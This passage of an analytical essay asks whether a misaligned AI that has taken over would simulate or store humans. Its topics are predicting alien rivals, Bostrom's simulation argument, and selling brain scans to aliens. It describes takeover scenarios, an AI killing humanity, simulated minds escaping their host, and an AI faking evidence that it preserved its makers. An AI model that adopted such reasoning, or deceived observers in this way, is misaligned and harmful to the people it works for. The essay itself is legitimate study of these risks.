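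Shulman and Bostrom's estimate covers only nervous systems, not bodies, plants, weather or the rest of the environment. They think simulating a physically exact environment would take far too much computation, but that nobody would need one to evolve intelligence. They also expect that the computation could be greatly reduced, because natural selection is inefficient and drives things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems. They say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that nobody knows which.

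An AI that wants to predict aliens could use only some of these savings. Shulman and Bostrom considered an engineer who wants intelligence by any route and can therefore use artificial worlds and tests that reward abstract reasoning. These shortcuts would change which minds evolve, and the AI wants to know which minds evolve naturally. It could leave out details that don't affect the outcome, but it would first have to find out which details those are.

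The number of failures could be a bigger problem. Hanson and colleagues conclude that only about one galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilisation, or one for every 10¹⁴ stars at their average of 100 million stars per galaxy. If an AI simulated planets from the beginning, almost all of its simulations would fail to produce one, although most of the failures would take little computing because no nervous system would evolve.

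The obvious solution is to start the simulation late in evolution. Shulman and Bostrom say that, under the hard-steps model, we could infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since the human line split from the chimpanzee line. A simulation that starts at that split might produce a technological species fairly often. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating everyone who has ever lived would also take about 20 billion times fewer operations than simulating all the nervous systems on Earth for a billion years.

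An AI trying to predict alien civilisations would be tempted to run many versions of human history, because they take little compute and it has good data to check them against. This may be the most likely way for that motive to lead to simulated humans. But the AI would learn mainly about species like us, and neighbouring civilisations may be nothing like us.

### Would coarse models be enough?

A commenter on *Our Reality* notes that engineers simulate cars and aeroplanes without modelling the molecules, because large-scale regularities make that unnecessary. The commenter suggests that, with the computing needed to simulate Earth in detail, an AI could instead run many orders of magnitude more histories in simplified form, perhaps without any conscious beings, and still predict roughly what kind of AI would result. *Our Reality* itself concedes that efficient simulations might contain no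 conscious observers, and that an AI might estimate the range of rivals without simulating anyone.

The example of the thousand histories partly undermines the commenter's point. Runs beyond the first few thousand add almost nothing, so a sensible AI would use its spare computing power to make the model more accurate. If human decisions depend on details of the brain that a simple model gets wrong, the AI has a reason to include those details.

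A superintelligence would need detailed simulations only where the detail changes its predictions. It could run a few histories in full detail, compare them with simplified versions of the same histories, and use the simplified model wherever the two agree. Most of the simulated people would then be rough imitations.

Another commenter suggests simulating in detail only the people directly involved in creating the AI. Suppose a history has a thousand of them, and the AI runs each for a hundred years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, this takes about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which the world's AI hardware of January 2026 could do in a little more than a day. At 10²² FLOP/s per brain, the same hardware would need over 30,000 years. Choosing the people is difficult because a technology race also depends on voters, investors and soldiers, and replacing them with crude models could bring back the errors that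 the detail was supposed to remove.

Detailed simulations would also be wasted if rivals turned out to be easy to predict. *Our Reality* raises the possibility that strategic reasoning leads all superintelligences to behave in similar ways, so that there is nothing to learn from how they came about. Hanson and colleagues make the related point that, over long periods, groups that spread tend to outnumber those that don't, whatever their individual motives. An AI could predict without simulating anyone that its neighbours will want territory, but whether they keep agreements or punish trespassers probably depends more on their history.

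### What stored individuals would add

For this purpose, the AI would hardly need scans of particular people, since typical humans it generated itself would usually work as well. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a non-human intelligence might simulate a world like ours just by trying different starting conditions for evolution, even if no Earth had ever existed.

The records could help the AI build the generator. Billions of scans would show how much human minds vary and which traits go together, and the AI could run a few stored people to check that its generated humans behave realistically. After that, running more of them would add little. Although eight billion people are an excellent sample of humanity, they share one evolutionary history, so they provide only one example of how intelligence evolves on a planet.

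The memory bank in AI 2027 also includes scans of other animals, which might be more useful than scans of humans. An octopus or a crow would give the AI a partly independent example of how intelligence evolves. The AI could therefore simulate more animals than people in the early stages of its research.

### The danger of modelling a rival too well

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, had a page warning developers against letting their AIs think about distant superintelligences. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail is in effect running one, and the simulated mind might escape or manipulate the AI running it. The AI might also believe that it is in a simulation and start doing what it thinks the simulators want, or give in to imagined blackmail. It could also harm conscious beings inside its own model of an alien civilisation, which the page called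 "mindcrime". No known task requires an early AI to think about aliens, so the page recommended designing early AIs not to.

In the comments, Paul Christiano called the worry about simulated hostile minds "really unconcerning" and warned that researchers would dismiss people who raised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that it mattered in particular for a powerful AI that developers have deliberately limited but that contains a smaller, hostile mind without those limits.

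A misaligned superintelligence isn't limited in that way and could probably contain a mind much smaller than itself, but it would have no reason to take the risk if it could get the answer more safely. *Our Reality* makes this argument about a paperclip maximiser. Simulating a rival could be dangerous, and real rivals might consider it a hostile act, so the maximiser simulates the species that would build the rival and infers the rest. The essay therefore expects our simulation to end or reset after we lose control to an AI. Turchin and colleagues similarly expect most simulations to end once they have modelled the arrival of superintelligence or an earlier catastrophe.

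Stopping the simulation there would leave out how the finished superintelligence behaves, which is what the AI most wants to know. It could learn part of this by letting the simulated engineers train weaker systems and studying how those systems acquire their goals. The simulation would then have to run up to the last few years before the species' own AI takeover, but no further.

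## Would it simulate its own past?

People built the AI, and much of what it first learned came from human writing, so human history is also the AI's own history. The idea that an advanced civilisation might simulate its own past is best known from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) also counts simulated variations on a civilisation's history as ancestor simulations.

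### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom argued that at least one of these statements must be true:

- Almost all civilisations at our level of technology die out before they can run ancestor simulations.
- Almost none of the civilisations that could run large numbers of them want to.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument compares two numbers of people. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become able to run ancestor simulations, *N* the average number that each of these runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that point. For every *H* people in an original history there are *pNH* people in simulated ones, so the fraction of observers like us who live in simulations is

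*pNH* / (*pNH* + *H*) = *pN* / (*pN* + 1).

*H* cancels, so the fraction depends only on *pN*, the average number of simulated histories for each original one. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand runs a thousand ancestor simulations and the rest run none. Then *pN* is 1, and half of all observers like us live in simulations. If that one civilisation runs a million, the fraction is 99.9%. Bostrom thought *N* could be enormous because a planet-sized computer could finish each simulation very quickly. If so, the fraction is close to 1 unless hardly any civilisations become able to run the simulations or hardly any want to.

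If 99.9% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you can't tell which group you are in, Bostrom thinks you should be 99.9% confident that you are simulated. He doesn't claim that the fraction is that high. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, gives his estimate of the chance that we are in a simulation as about 20%, with the rest going to the other two alternatives.

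### The 2011 correction

Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician, later found a mistake in the formula. It uses the same average population for every civilisation, but the civilisations that run simulations might have had unusually few people. Suppose one civilisation of 900 billion people dies out, and another of 100 billion runs one ancestor simulation. The formula gives 1/3 as the simulated fraction, but only 100 billion of the 1,100 billion people are simulated, or about 9%.

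A larger difference can make all three alternatives false. Imagine 99 civilisations of 100 billion people that each run a thousand ancestor simulations, and one civilisation of a billion billion people that never runs any. Nearly every civilisation has the technology and uses it, yet about 99% of everyone who ever lives is not simulated.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The first assumes that average populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of a million is enough. If simulating civilisations average 100 billion people, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to break the argument. That would mean 20 billion people alive at a time for about 100 million years.

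The other repair compares only people at the same point in history. For example, we could rank everyone in a civilisation by how close their birth was to the invention of the first 1 MHz processor. Only one person can be number one billion, however large the civilisation grows. If most histories that contain such a person are simulated, then that person is probably simulated, whatever the population at other times. This repair is more useful for thinking about misaligned AI because populations could differ a lot between civilisations. One that loses control to an AI soon after inventing computers has a short history, while a more careful one might last for millions of years.

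*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* claims that both repaired versions of the simulation argument still contain serious errors, which were found by translating the versions into formal logic. The paper fixes the errors but argues that the resulting arguments are much less impressive than they first seemed.

### Makers instead of ancestors

Bostrom's argument depends on whether anyone develops the technology to run simulations, and a misaligned AI that took over would have it. A takeover therefore isn't an example of the first alternative, even though humans die out, because the AI could still run ancestor simulations if it wanted to.

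Bostrom's case for expecting someone to run ancestor simulations fits human descendants better than it fits an AI. Plenty of people today trace their family trees or re-enact old battles, and some of their descendants would probably enjoy simulating the past. It would only take a few of them. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom phrased the second alternative in terms of whether a civilisation contains wealthy individuals who want to run ancestor simulations and are free to do so. A civilisation of billions of independent people would have to be strikingly uniform to contain none. A single AI that cares only about proving theorems has no such individuals within it. In an AI with the jumble of drives that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine, one of those drives could lead to ancestor simulations, but only if it gets some of the computing.

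Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, names ethics, expense and disinterest as possible reasons not to create simulations. Future humans might ban ancestor simulations on ethical grounds, because they would repeat every plague and massacre. A misaligned AI with no concern for humans would not have that objection, though it would be more likely than future humans to have no interest in running such simulations.

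The AI's past is also much shorter than all of human history, which Bostrom pictured simulating. Its immediate origin is a few years of engineering by perhaps a few thousand people. Because they worked on computers, much of what they did survives as code, logs, messages and saved versions of earlier models, which makes it better documented than most historical events.

In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), Bostrom says that going beyond the three alternatives requires thinking about the specific motives of advanced civilisations. He advises being diffident about this but not entirely despairing. For an AI, four motives seem worth considering, and for each we can ask whether documents would do just as well as simulated people.

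### How its values arose

An AI might want to know why it has the goals it has, perhaps to build successors that share them. Its makers influenced those goals through the training data, the code and the rewards. If the AI still has these files, it can repeat its own training more or less exactly, or change one thing and see how the result differs. It doesn't need to simulate the engineers who chose the data, because their thoughts affected the outcome only through what they put into the files.

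The AI might still ask what a more cautious company would have produced, but it could answer that by training models on the kind of data and rewards such a company would have used. Knowing where a goal came from also gives it no reason to change the goal, just as people who learn that their taste for sugar helped their ancestors survive usually go on liking sugar.

One exception is an AI whose training left it wanting to do whatever its human raters would have approved of. Their judgements would matter to it for as long as it existed, and it could have new questions for them every day. An accurate statistical model of the raters would probably be enough for most of these questions, but the AI might simulate them from their brain scans for the hard cases.

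### The years when people built AIs

An AI might be more interested in what could have happened in those years than in what did. It might want to know how close people came to stopping it, or what other AIs they might have built. Documents are a poor substitute for simulation here, because they don't record events that never happened.

Jaan Tallinn, an entrepreneur who helped launch Skype, proposed a motive of this kind at a conference. In *Why Now?* (Tallinn 2012), superintelligences in distant parts of the universe want to communicate but can't reach one another, so each simulates the others instead. To find interesting partners, a superintelligence has to try many possible minds, and to save computing it simulates any shared history only once. It follows one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, goes back one step, changes something and runs forward again. Then it goes back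 two steps, and so on.

The result is a tree with most of its branches near the end. Tallinn suggests that this could explain why we find ourselves shortly before superintelligence, which would otherwise be a surprising coincidence. But the explanation may imply that we should be very close to the end. If the number of branches doubles every simulated month, half of all simulated time falls in the last month, and moments at the end outnumber those four years earlier by about 280 trillion to one. Anyone who could see that superintelligence was still years away would then have strong evidence against being in such a simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki mention a similar possibility. If simulators always shut down histories that take too long to reach a certain technology, people who have already waited longer than that are probably not in one. Tallinn's idea still works if the number of branches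 doubles slowly, say once a decade, but it then explains our position less well because the branches are much less concentrated near the end.

Tallinn calls all this a hypothesis, and it depends on an AI wanting to talk to minds it will never meet. An AI that only wants to know which other AIs were possible could use the same shortcuts it would use to predict alien civilisations.

The idea behind Fermi simulations also appears in *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), an appeal addressed to the AI itself. Turchin tells the AI that humans might be useful inside such simulations and therefore worth preserving. This is one of about 40 arguments. He says each has a small probability of being true, and he hopes that together they will outweigh the tiny value of the atoms in human bodies. An AI could accept the argument about Fermi simulations and still not simulate anyone, since a possible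 future use is a reason to keep the records.

### A taste for history

Human writing is full of history, and a model trained on it might come to care about the past much as people do. The earlier evidence on accidental drives suggests this is possible, but the drive might not be directed at human lives. A system that learned about the past from text might just like historical texts, and it would have an enormous number of them.

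If the AI wants to know what happened in the past, its best sources are documents and the memories stored in brain scans. A simulation can't supply missing facts, but it can help the AI choose between explanations. The AI could simulate several versions of an event and see which ones produce the documents that survive. Historians do this in their heads, and the AI might need to simulate only a meeting or two to do it much better.

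If the AI wants to watch the past, a simulation can show it events that documents only describe. But viewers of historical films are usually satisfied with actors, and an AI might be equally satisfied with lookalikes unless it cared whether the people it watched had minds.

### Keeping relics

A relic is valuable because of what happened to it. A museum might keep a general's actual coat and have no interest in an identical new one. An AI that valued things this way would have a strong reason to keep brain scans, since they are the only remaining traces of particular people. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls it very unlikely that an AI would care specifically about preserving its history and about keeping humans alive for that purpose.

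Running a scan adds nothing to its value as a relic. New experiences would immediately start to make the simulated person less like the one the AI wanted to preserve. The AI could run a copy and leave the original file alone, but it would still need a reason to do so. Some collectors do want their relics to work. Volunteers on heritage railways, for example, spend years restoring old steam engines so that they can drive them. An AI with a similar taste might occasionally run a few people, but that taste is more specific than wanting to keep them, so it is less likely to arise by accident.

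### Could it replay what really happened?

An AI would have trouble producing an exact copy of its past. In AI 2027, the brain scans date from mid-2030, just after the people scanned had died. To start a simulation in 2020, the AI would need everyone's brain as it was in 2020, which it could only infer from memories and documents. If about 100 billion people have ever been born, the 8.2 billion alive today are only 8% of them, so most people in history left no scan.

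Even a simulation with perfect starting conditions might not reproduce the past. Chalmers notes that brains are noisy, so any neuron could easily have fired slightly earlier or later. Small differences in timing change conversations and which sperm fertilises an egg. A simulation starting in 1900 would soon contain children who never existed, and by the present day almost no one in it would have lived in our history. Joseph Carlsmith imagines ancestor simulations of this kind in his work on the simulation argument. Most of the people in them never existed, and the simulators reconstructed the personalities of the famous ones from patchy evidence.

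This is a serious problem only for an AI that wants the truth about its own past, since exploring variations doesn't require an accurate replay. For the same reason, Chalmers thinks his own argument needs only humanlike simulations, in which each person is someone who might have lived.

A successful replay would also be a one-off, because once the AI has stored the results, running the same history again teaches it nothing. But Bostrom's argument needs large numbers of simulations. If every civilisation ended with an AI that replayed its history exactly once, *pN* would be 1, but only half of all observers like us would be simulated. If fewer civilisations did this, the fraction would be smaller. The fraction of simulated observers gets close to 1 only if some AIs run the past many times, and the main reason to do that is to study variations.

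### What it would mean for us

The more often misaligned AIs run ancestor simulations, the more likely it is that we are in one. Suppose that a third of civilisations at our level lose control to a misaligned AI, which was Nate Soares's wild guess about advanced aliens, and that only these AIs run ancestor simulations. The table gives the fraction of observers like us who live in simulations, if simulated and real populations are similar in size and everyone in the simulations has a mind.

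| Share of these AIs that run ancestor simulations | 1 simulation each | 1,000 each | 1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% | 97% | 99.997% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 3% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.000003% | 0.003% | 3% |

Even a very rare motive could therefore matter if the AIs that have it run enough simulations. But the table also shows that the formula can't give a useful probability unless we know how common the motive is and how many simulations it leads to, and we can only guess at both.

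The simulated share also depends on who in the simulation has a mind. Turchin's contents list includes the idea that we live in a simulation centred on the people who create the AI. Take the entry in which one AI in ten runs a thousand simulations, and suppose that only a thousand engineers in each simulation have minds, while mindless lookalikes play the other 8.2 billion people. The simulated share of all the people with minds living at this time then falls from 97% to about 0.0004%. One of those engineers would still have to put the chance of being simulated at 97%.

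Chalmers doubts that such small simulations are easy to run. People remember long conversations with friends and colleagues, and simulating the other side convincingly takes something close to a full simulation of the other person. Those people have friends too, so a simulation of one city tends to grow until it includes most of the world. He also thinks the scientific reasons for running large simulations are clearer. Even if simulations of one person outnumbered simulations of billions by a million to one, most simulated people would still be in the large ones. He tentatively gives at least a one in ten chance that, if we are simulated, our simulation is small.

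Chalmers also defends the assumption that simulated people could be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on physical processes in living neurons, such as electrical oscillations, which a program would represent but not have. Chalmers replies that the computer running the program has real patterns of cause and effect that match those among neurons. He adds that even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that simulations can be conscious, and a 10% chance that anybody makes many of them, should think there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, if the two are independent.

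In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that seeing the exact books on your shelf wouldn't show that you are in the original history, even if every simulation were inaccurate and none reproduced those books. He thinks a person who had not yet seen any shelf would have no reason to expect those books in the original history rather than in a simulated one. With one original history and nine simulated ones of the same size, the books are equally likely to turn up in any of the ten, so seeing them leaves a 90% chance of being simulated.

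Carlsmith is wary of where this reasoning leads. Even if science showed that simulations were almost impossible, someone could propose a universe in which simulators run many worlds where science shows the same thing. The people in those simulations could vastly outnumber any real people with that evidence. Unless we had started by giving that universe an extraordinarily low probability, we would have to conclude that we live in it, and no evidence could change our minds.

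Carlsmith has a similar objection to *Simulation expectation* (Thomas 2021), which argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. On his reading, the argument works roughly as follows. Suppose you start by assuming that you are not simulated, and you think there is a 99% chance that humanity never runs simulations and a 1% chance that it runs a million. If it does run a million, you are a million times more likely to be in one of them than to be one of the original people. If you keep the first two probabilities in the same proportion, you become 99.99% confident that you are simulated. Carlsmith replies that you don't have to keep them in proportion. You could instead leave the 99% about where it was and give almost no probability to our being the original people in a universe full of simulations.

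Thomas also denies that discovering many simulations in progress, or running them ourselves, must increase the odds that we are in one. So if an AI in our world began to simulate its past, that might be weaker evidence about whether we are in a simulation than the table suggests.

Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects that the simulation argument starts by requiring us to doubt that we live outside a simulation while still trusting what we have learned about brains and computers. He sees no good reason to be sceptical about one and not the other. Chalmers answers that people in a simulation can still have mostly true beliefs about the world they live in, but he accepts that they may know nothing about the laws of the world outside it. Our ideas about what a misaligned AI would want come entirely from this world, so they might be a poor guide to an AI that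 was simulating us.

Chalmers finds it quite plausible that any simulator would be an AI. He also discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's point that a simulator who made our world would be responsible for its plagues and genocides, and so could not be good. Religious thinkers have long debated the same problem about God, and Chalmers thinks the traditional answers are about as convincing for a simulator as they are for God. He suspects that a creator of our world, if there is one, is morally imperfect at best. An AI indifferent to us would fit that description, but so would many other kinds of simulator.

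Tallinn argues that believing we are simulated shouldn't change how we behave. Simulators presumably care about the results, so what we do could affect their world. And if the original people are similar enough to us, they will make the same choices we do, and nobody outside their world will be there to limit the damage.

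## Could it sell stored humans to alien civilisations?

An AI that wants only to prove theorems might still keep humans if somebody would pay for them. The payment could be stars or computing power, which would help it prove more theorems, so even an AI that values resources linearly would accept. This is causal trade if the buyer and seller can meet or send each other signals. Whether payers the AI has no contact with could also influence it is a separate question.

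### How a sale would work

The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes an AI that keeps records of the people who once lived and sends out probes to harvest every star it can reach. It meets distant aliens whose own superintelligence defends them, and some of the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after a takeover. They remark that the humans in the alien zoo could debate whether "everyone died" was technically true, but they don't consider the story a happy one.

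The full sequence would be roughly this:

1. The AI scans people's brains around the time it kills them, and stores the scans.
2. It expands until it meets another civilisation, perhaps hundreds of millions of years later.
3. The two sides decide to trade instead of fighting.
4. The AI convinces the buyer that the records are genuine.
5. They exchange the data for payment.
6. The buyer runs the humans.

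If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all six happening would be 1 in 64. The 50% figure is only for illustration, and some steps are probably much likelier than others.

A strong AI doesn't need to trade with aliens who can't defend themselves. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take humans apart and rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. It could do the same to defenceless aliens. The likely buyers of stored humans are therefore civilisations about as powerful as the AI, whose resources it can't take by force.

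Such a buyer could offer galaxies near the border between them, or its own data, which it could send by laser. No court could enforce the deal, but they could trade in instalments. If the AI sent a million people at a time, the sale would take about 8,200 instalments, and a side that cheated could gain only one instalment.

Once the AI has been paid, it has no further interest in what happens to the data. The buyer decides whether to run the stored humans, so the AI could make a great deal of money from them without ever running one.

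### How likely Soares and Greenblatt think it is

In comments on his 2023 post, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He had left this out because people who ask why an AI would kill us usually want to know why it wouldn't leave us alone or trade with us directly. He also listed the sale among the "galaxy-brained" reasons an AI might spare humans, which he found relatively implausible. He hadn't tried to work out whether humans were more likely to end up in an alien zoo than to be wiped out, because humanity would lose nearly all of its possible future either way.

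His views are consistent, because the sale can be unlikely even though the supplement ranks it above other ways for humans to survive a takeover. When Greenblatt argued in 2025 that trade would probably save people, Soares replied that he was sceptical of such high probabilities for an outcome that looked "somewhat specific and narrow". He also expected most versions to include a step that most people would call death. For example, the aliens might buy several copies of the same person, run them billions of years later or distort their minds first.

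In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance at 75% that trade would give AIs reason to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. His estimate assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade, in which the parties never interact, and that nobody else offers them more for some other outcome. He didn't say how likely either assumption was. If the first had a 60% chance and the second 70%, the overall figure would fall to about 32%.

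His 75% is also a poor guide to whether an AI would sell scans, because it is about keeping people alive and includes payers the AI never meets as well as aliens it does meet. Neither Greenblatt nor Soares has published a probability that an AI sells stored humans to aliens it has met and the aliens then run them.

Greenblatt's main argument is that trade needs very few buyers. Most civilisations may have better uses for their resources, but it would be enough if a tiny fraction of them spent a modest share on helping people like us. He also thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death.

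One of Greenblatt's critics in the comments thought that even a 10% chance of humans straightforwardly surviving through trade was too high. The critic compared his reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. The usual objection to the wager is that different possible gods might reward different things. The critic argued that aliens could likewise want almost anything, so they are unlikely to want exactly what living humans want for themselves.

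This is a good objection to the idea that trade would let people carry on with their lives, but a much weaker objection to the idea that trade would lead an AI to keep records. If the AI can't guess what its customers will want, it should keep the version of humanity that the widest range of customers could use.

### Why aliens might care when the AI doesn't

A commenter on Soares's 2023 post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to put humans in a zoo. The commenter's possible answer was that there is only one AI but there may be many alien civilisations, so some might care about humans even if the average one doesn't.

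If the AI eventually meets a dozen alien civilisations, and each independently has a 1% chance of wanting to buy human records, the chance of at least one buyer is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that chance falls to about 1.2%.

The chances that different civilisations would want to buy stored humans may not be independent. If most civilisations lose control of their AIs, most of the seller's neighbours will be misaligned AIs too, and they may be indifferent to humans for the same reasons as the seller. The number of civilisations then matters less than the number that kept control. But a buyer could sell copies to neighbours that the original AI will never reach, and one of those might be more interested.

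### A product that anyone can copy

A brain scan is a file, so the AI would still have it after selling a copy, but the buyer could resell it too. Suppose three neighbouring civilisations would each pay 100 galaxies for a scan, and the AI sells to one of them at that price. If the AI and its first customer then both offer copies to the other two, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of transmission. The AI earns little more than 100 galaxies instead of 300. It might earn even less, because each civilisation can pay less by waiting for another to buy first.

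Distance protects the price from resale to some extent. An AI surrounded by neighbours can sell to each of them directly, while two neighbours on opposite sides of its territory may need hundreds of millions of years to reach each other, so a buyer in a hurry will pay the AI rather than wait for a resold copy. But once the AI has sold the records, it can't make them rare again. It also can't raise the price by promising to delete its own copies, because the buyer can't check that none are left.

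The AI could protect its records by selling answers instead of files. A buyer who wanted to know how people behave under some law or threat would send the question, and the AI would run the simulated humans itself and report the result. It could charge for every question. But the buyer would have to trust the report, whereas it could test a file for itself.

Buyers of information also have trouble judging what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. A seller can get around it by giving away a sample. The AI might hand over a few thousand of its eight billion stored people. To check that they worked, the buyer would probably run some of them, who might be the first stored humans to run.

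### Proving that they lived

Aliens with their own superintelligence could generate humanlike minds without buying any, especially once the AI's samples had shown them what humans were like. They couldn't produce the particular people who lived or a true record of Earth's history on their own, but only a buyer who cared about authenticity would pay much for those.

Such a buyer would have to worry about forgery. An AI with the planet-sized computer that Bostrom described could quickly simulate all of human history and sell scans of the simulated people. The scans would contain billions of memories that agreed with one another, so checking them for consistency would not reveal the fraud. The forgery would also involve simulating more humans than an honest sale would.

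A careful AI could prepare evidence early that its records of humans are genuine. Cryptographers can reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint. If the AI beamed the fingerprint of its records into space soon after the takeover, anyone who received it could later confirm that the records were at least that old. A young AI could not easily have invented them, because simulating all of human history would take too much computing. If computing kept growing on its recent trend until mid-2030, the simulation would take all the world's AI hardware more than a century, even at 10¹⁴ operations per second for each brain.

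Sending 256 bits would use almost no resources, but the method works only if somebody receives the signal and can tell how old the AI was at the time. The buyer could estimate the AI's age by looking at the Sun, which would still be shining normally if the AI had not yet surrounded it with machinery.

### Who would buy

Buyers would want humans for different reasons, and their reasons affect whether they would run them.

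| Buyer | What they want | Would a stored scan do? | Would they run people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers | Good lives for the people who died | Yes | Yes |
| Zookeepers | Humans to keep or watch | Yes | Yes, on their own terms |
| Researchers | Evidence about evolved species, or about the seller | Yes | Perhaps a sample |
| Hostile buyers | A way to threaten someone who cares about humans | Yes | Perhaps |
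| Preservers | A human society that never stopped | No | Already living |

Alien researchers might be the most reliable customers, because they don't have to like humans to want them. A civilisation that has just met a powerful AI will want to know what the AI is likely to do, and the people who trained it are good evidence of that. The AI may not want a potential enemy to have that evidence, so it could sell everyone except those people, or charge much more for them.

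In his notes, Greenblatt mentions threats as an unlikely reason for an AI to harm people. The AI might threaten to hurt humans itself, or somebody might pay it to carry out a threat, and he thinks the result would probably be worse than death. Such threats need a target who cares what happens to the humans, so rescuers known to pay generously for humans would also make human records more valuable to a blackmailer.

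The critic who raised Pascal's wager argued that a stored copy would attract more bidders than a living society. Some altruists might prefer the original people to descendants who had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Other buyers, whom the critic called "Weird Curious Zookeepers", might be interested in humans only as curiosities. An AI with scans could sell to both, and it could rebuild the solar system later if a customer wanted that. It would lose only the few customers who insisted on an original society that had never been interrupted, and competition among the rest would raise the price.

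Greenblatt disagreed. He thought that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources than storing them, and that much of the motive to help humans would come from wanting to satisfy their preferences. Many people consider being uploaded without consent a kind of death. Another commenter suggested that a significant part of the population would fear being traded to an alien zoo more than dying.

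The critic has the better argument if the aliens arrive hundreds of millions of years later. Half a billion years ago, our ancestors were small fishlike animals, and if people were left to breed for another half billion years, their descendants would probably be as different from us as we are from those animals. A scan doesn't evolve, so a buyer who wanted the humans of 2030 could get them only from storage, unless the AI had somehow stopped the living ones from changing.

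This is an argument for storing people instead of keeping a living society. It gives the AI no reason to run a copy while it waits, but no reason to avoid running one either, since the original file would stay untouched.

### Storage against a small chance of a sale

Suppose that a sale would bring a payment worth *V*, that the chance of making one is *p*, and that keeping the records costs *C*. The AI should keep them if

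*pV* > *C*.

Suppose the AI ends up with a million galaxies of 100 million stars each, or 10¹⁴ stars, which is within the range that Hanson and colleagues predict. At one petabyte per person, scans of 8.2 billion people would fill about 270 billion of today's largest hard drives and weigh about 190 million tonnes. That is roughly a tenth of the weight of steel the world makes in a year, which would be a noticeable burden just after a takeover. If the AI replaced all the drives every ten years for a billion years and recycled nothing, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of material, or a hundred-billionth of the mass of the Sun.

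Making the scans would take far more resources than storing them. Greenblatt estimates that scanning might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or 100 stars here, while preserving the Earth might use up to a billionth, or 100,000 stars. The table gives the smallest chance of a sale that would make each policy worthwhile.

| Payment | Scans already exist | AI must make the scans | AI preserves the Earth |
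|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1 in 100 billion | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 10,000 stars | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 100 | Never worthwhile |
| 1 galaxy | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 galaxies | 1 in 10²² | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

Once the AI has scanned humans, almost any chance of finding a buyer would justify keeping the scans. Making them in the first place would require a better chance of a sale, and the AI would have to estimate that chance early on, when it knew little about aliens.

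These figures assume a patient AI. If it valued each year one millionth less than the year before, a payment 500 million years away would be worth about 10⁻²¹⁷ of its face value, and no possible price would justify using even one hard drive to store humans. At one billionth less per year, the payment would keep about 60% of its value. Whether an AI would save humans for resale could therefore depend on a small difference in its preferences that its designers would probably not think to check.

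The same arithmetic also justifies keeping beetle genomes, extinct languages and anything else aliens might want, so humans would be one of a huge number of stored items. A chance of a sale that is large enough to justify storage may also be far too small to give the stored people much hope. A commenter on Greenblatt's post called paused uploads effectively dead because the AI would probably never meet aliens who valued them. If the chance of selling humans for a galaxy were one in a million, an AI that already had the scans would be right to keep them, but the humans would almost certainly never run.

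### Keeping humans as proof of good behaviour

An argument from 2026 gives a different reason for an AI to consider aliens before it kills anyone. If future alien neighbours learned that it had wiped out its makers, they might refuse to cooperate with it or even punish it, especially if their own AI still served the species that built it. Extinction can't be undone, and keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of the AI's resources, so a cautious AI might preserve them even if it only thought such aliens might exist.

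But if preserving humans takes so few resources, it may be weak evidence that an AI is kind. If it uses a billionth of an AI's resources and a good reputation is worth a thousandth, a ruthless AI would preserve its makers as readily as a kind one, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Treating humans much more generously than necessary would be better evidence, just as a billionaire who gives away half their fortune is more convincing than one who gives away a few dollars. Still, even a weak signal could save people. If every sensible AI preserves its makers, an AI that didn't would look reckless, and that may be enough to make all of them do it.

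Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs may have better ways to establish trust, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI that both sides trust. How an AI once treated its makers would then hardly matter. But an AI that opens its mind to a stranger exposes its goals and weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might show it a fake mind in return. This is a real danger at first contact, when neither side knows which is stronger, but less of one in the joint project, where each side can check the new AI without revealing itself.

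Faked evidence is a bigger problem for the 2026 argument. Checking from a distance whether humans were doing well would be very hard for aliens, so an AI could kill everyone and fake the evidence. If the aliens expected that, they would ignore the evidence, and the AI would have no reason to preserve anyone. The only reply given is that an AI that really had preserved its makers would want to make this easy to check, perhaps by inviting observers or leaving durable records.

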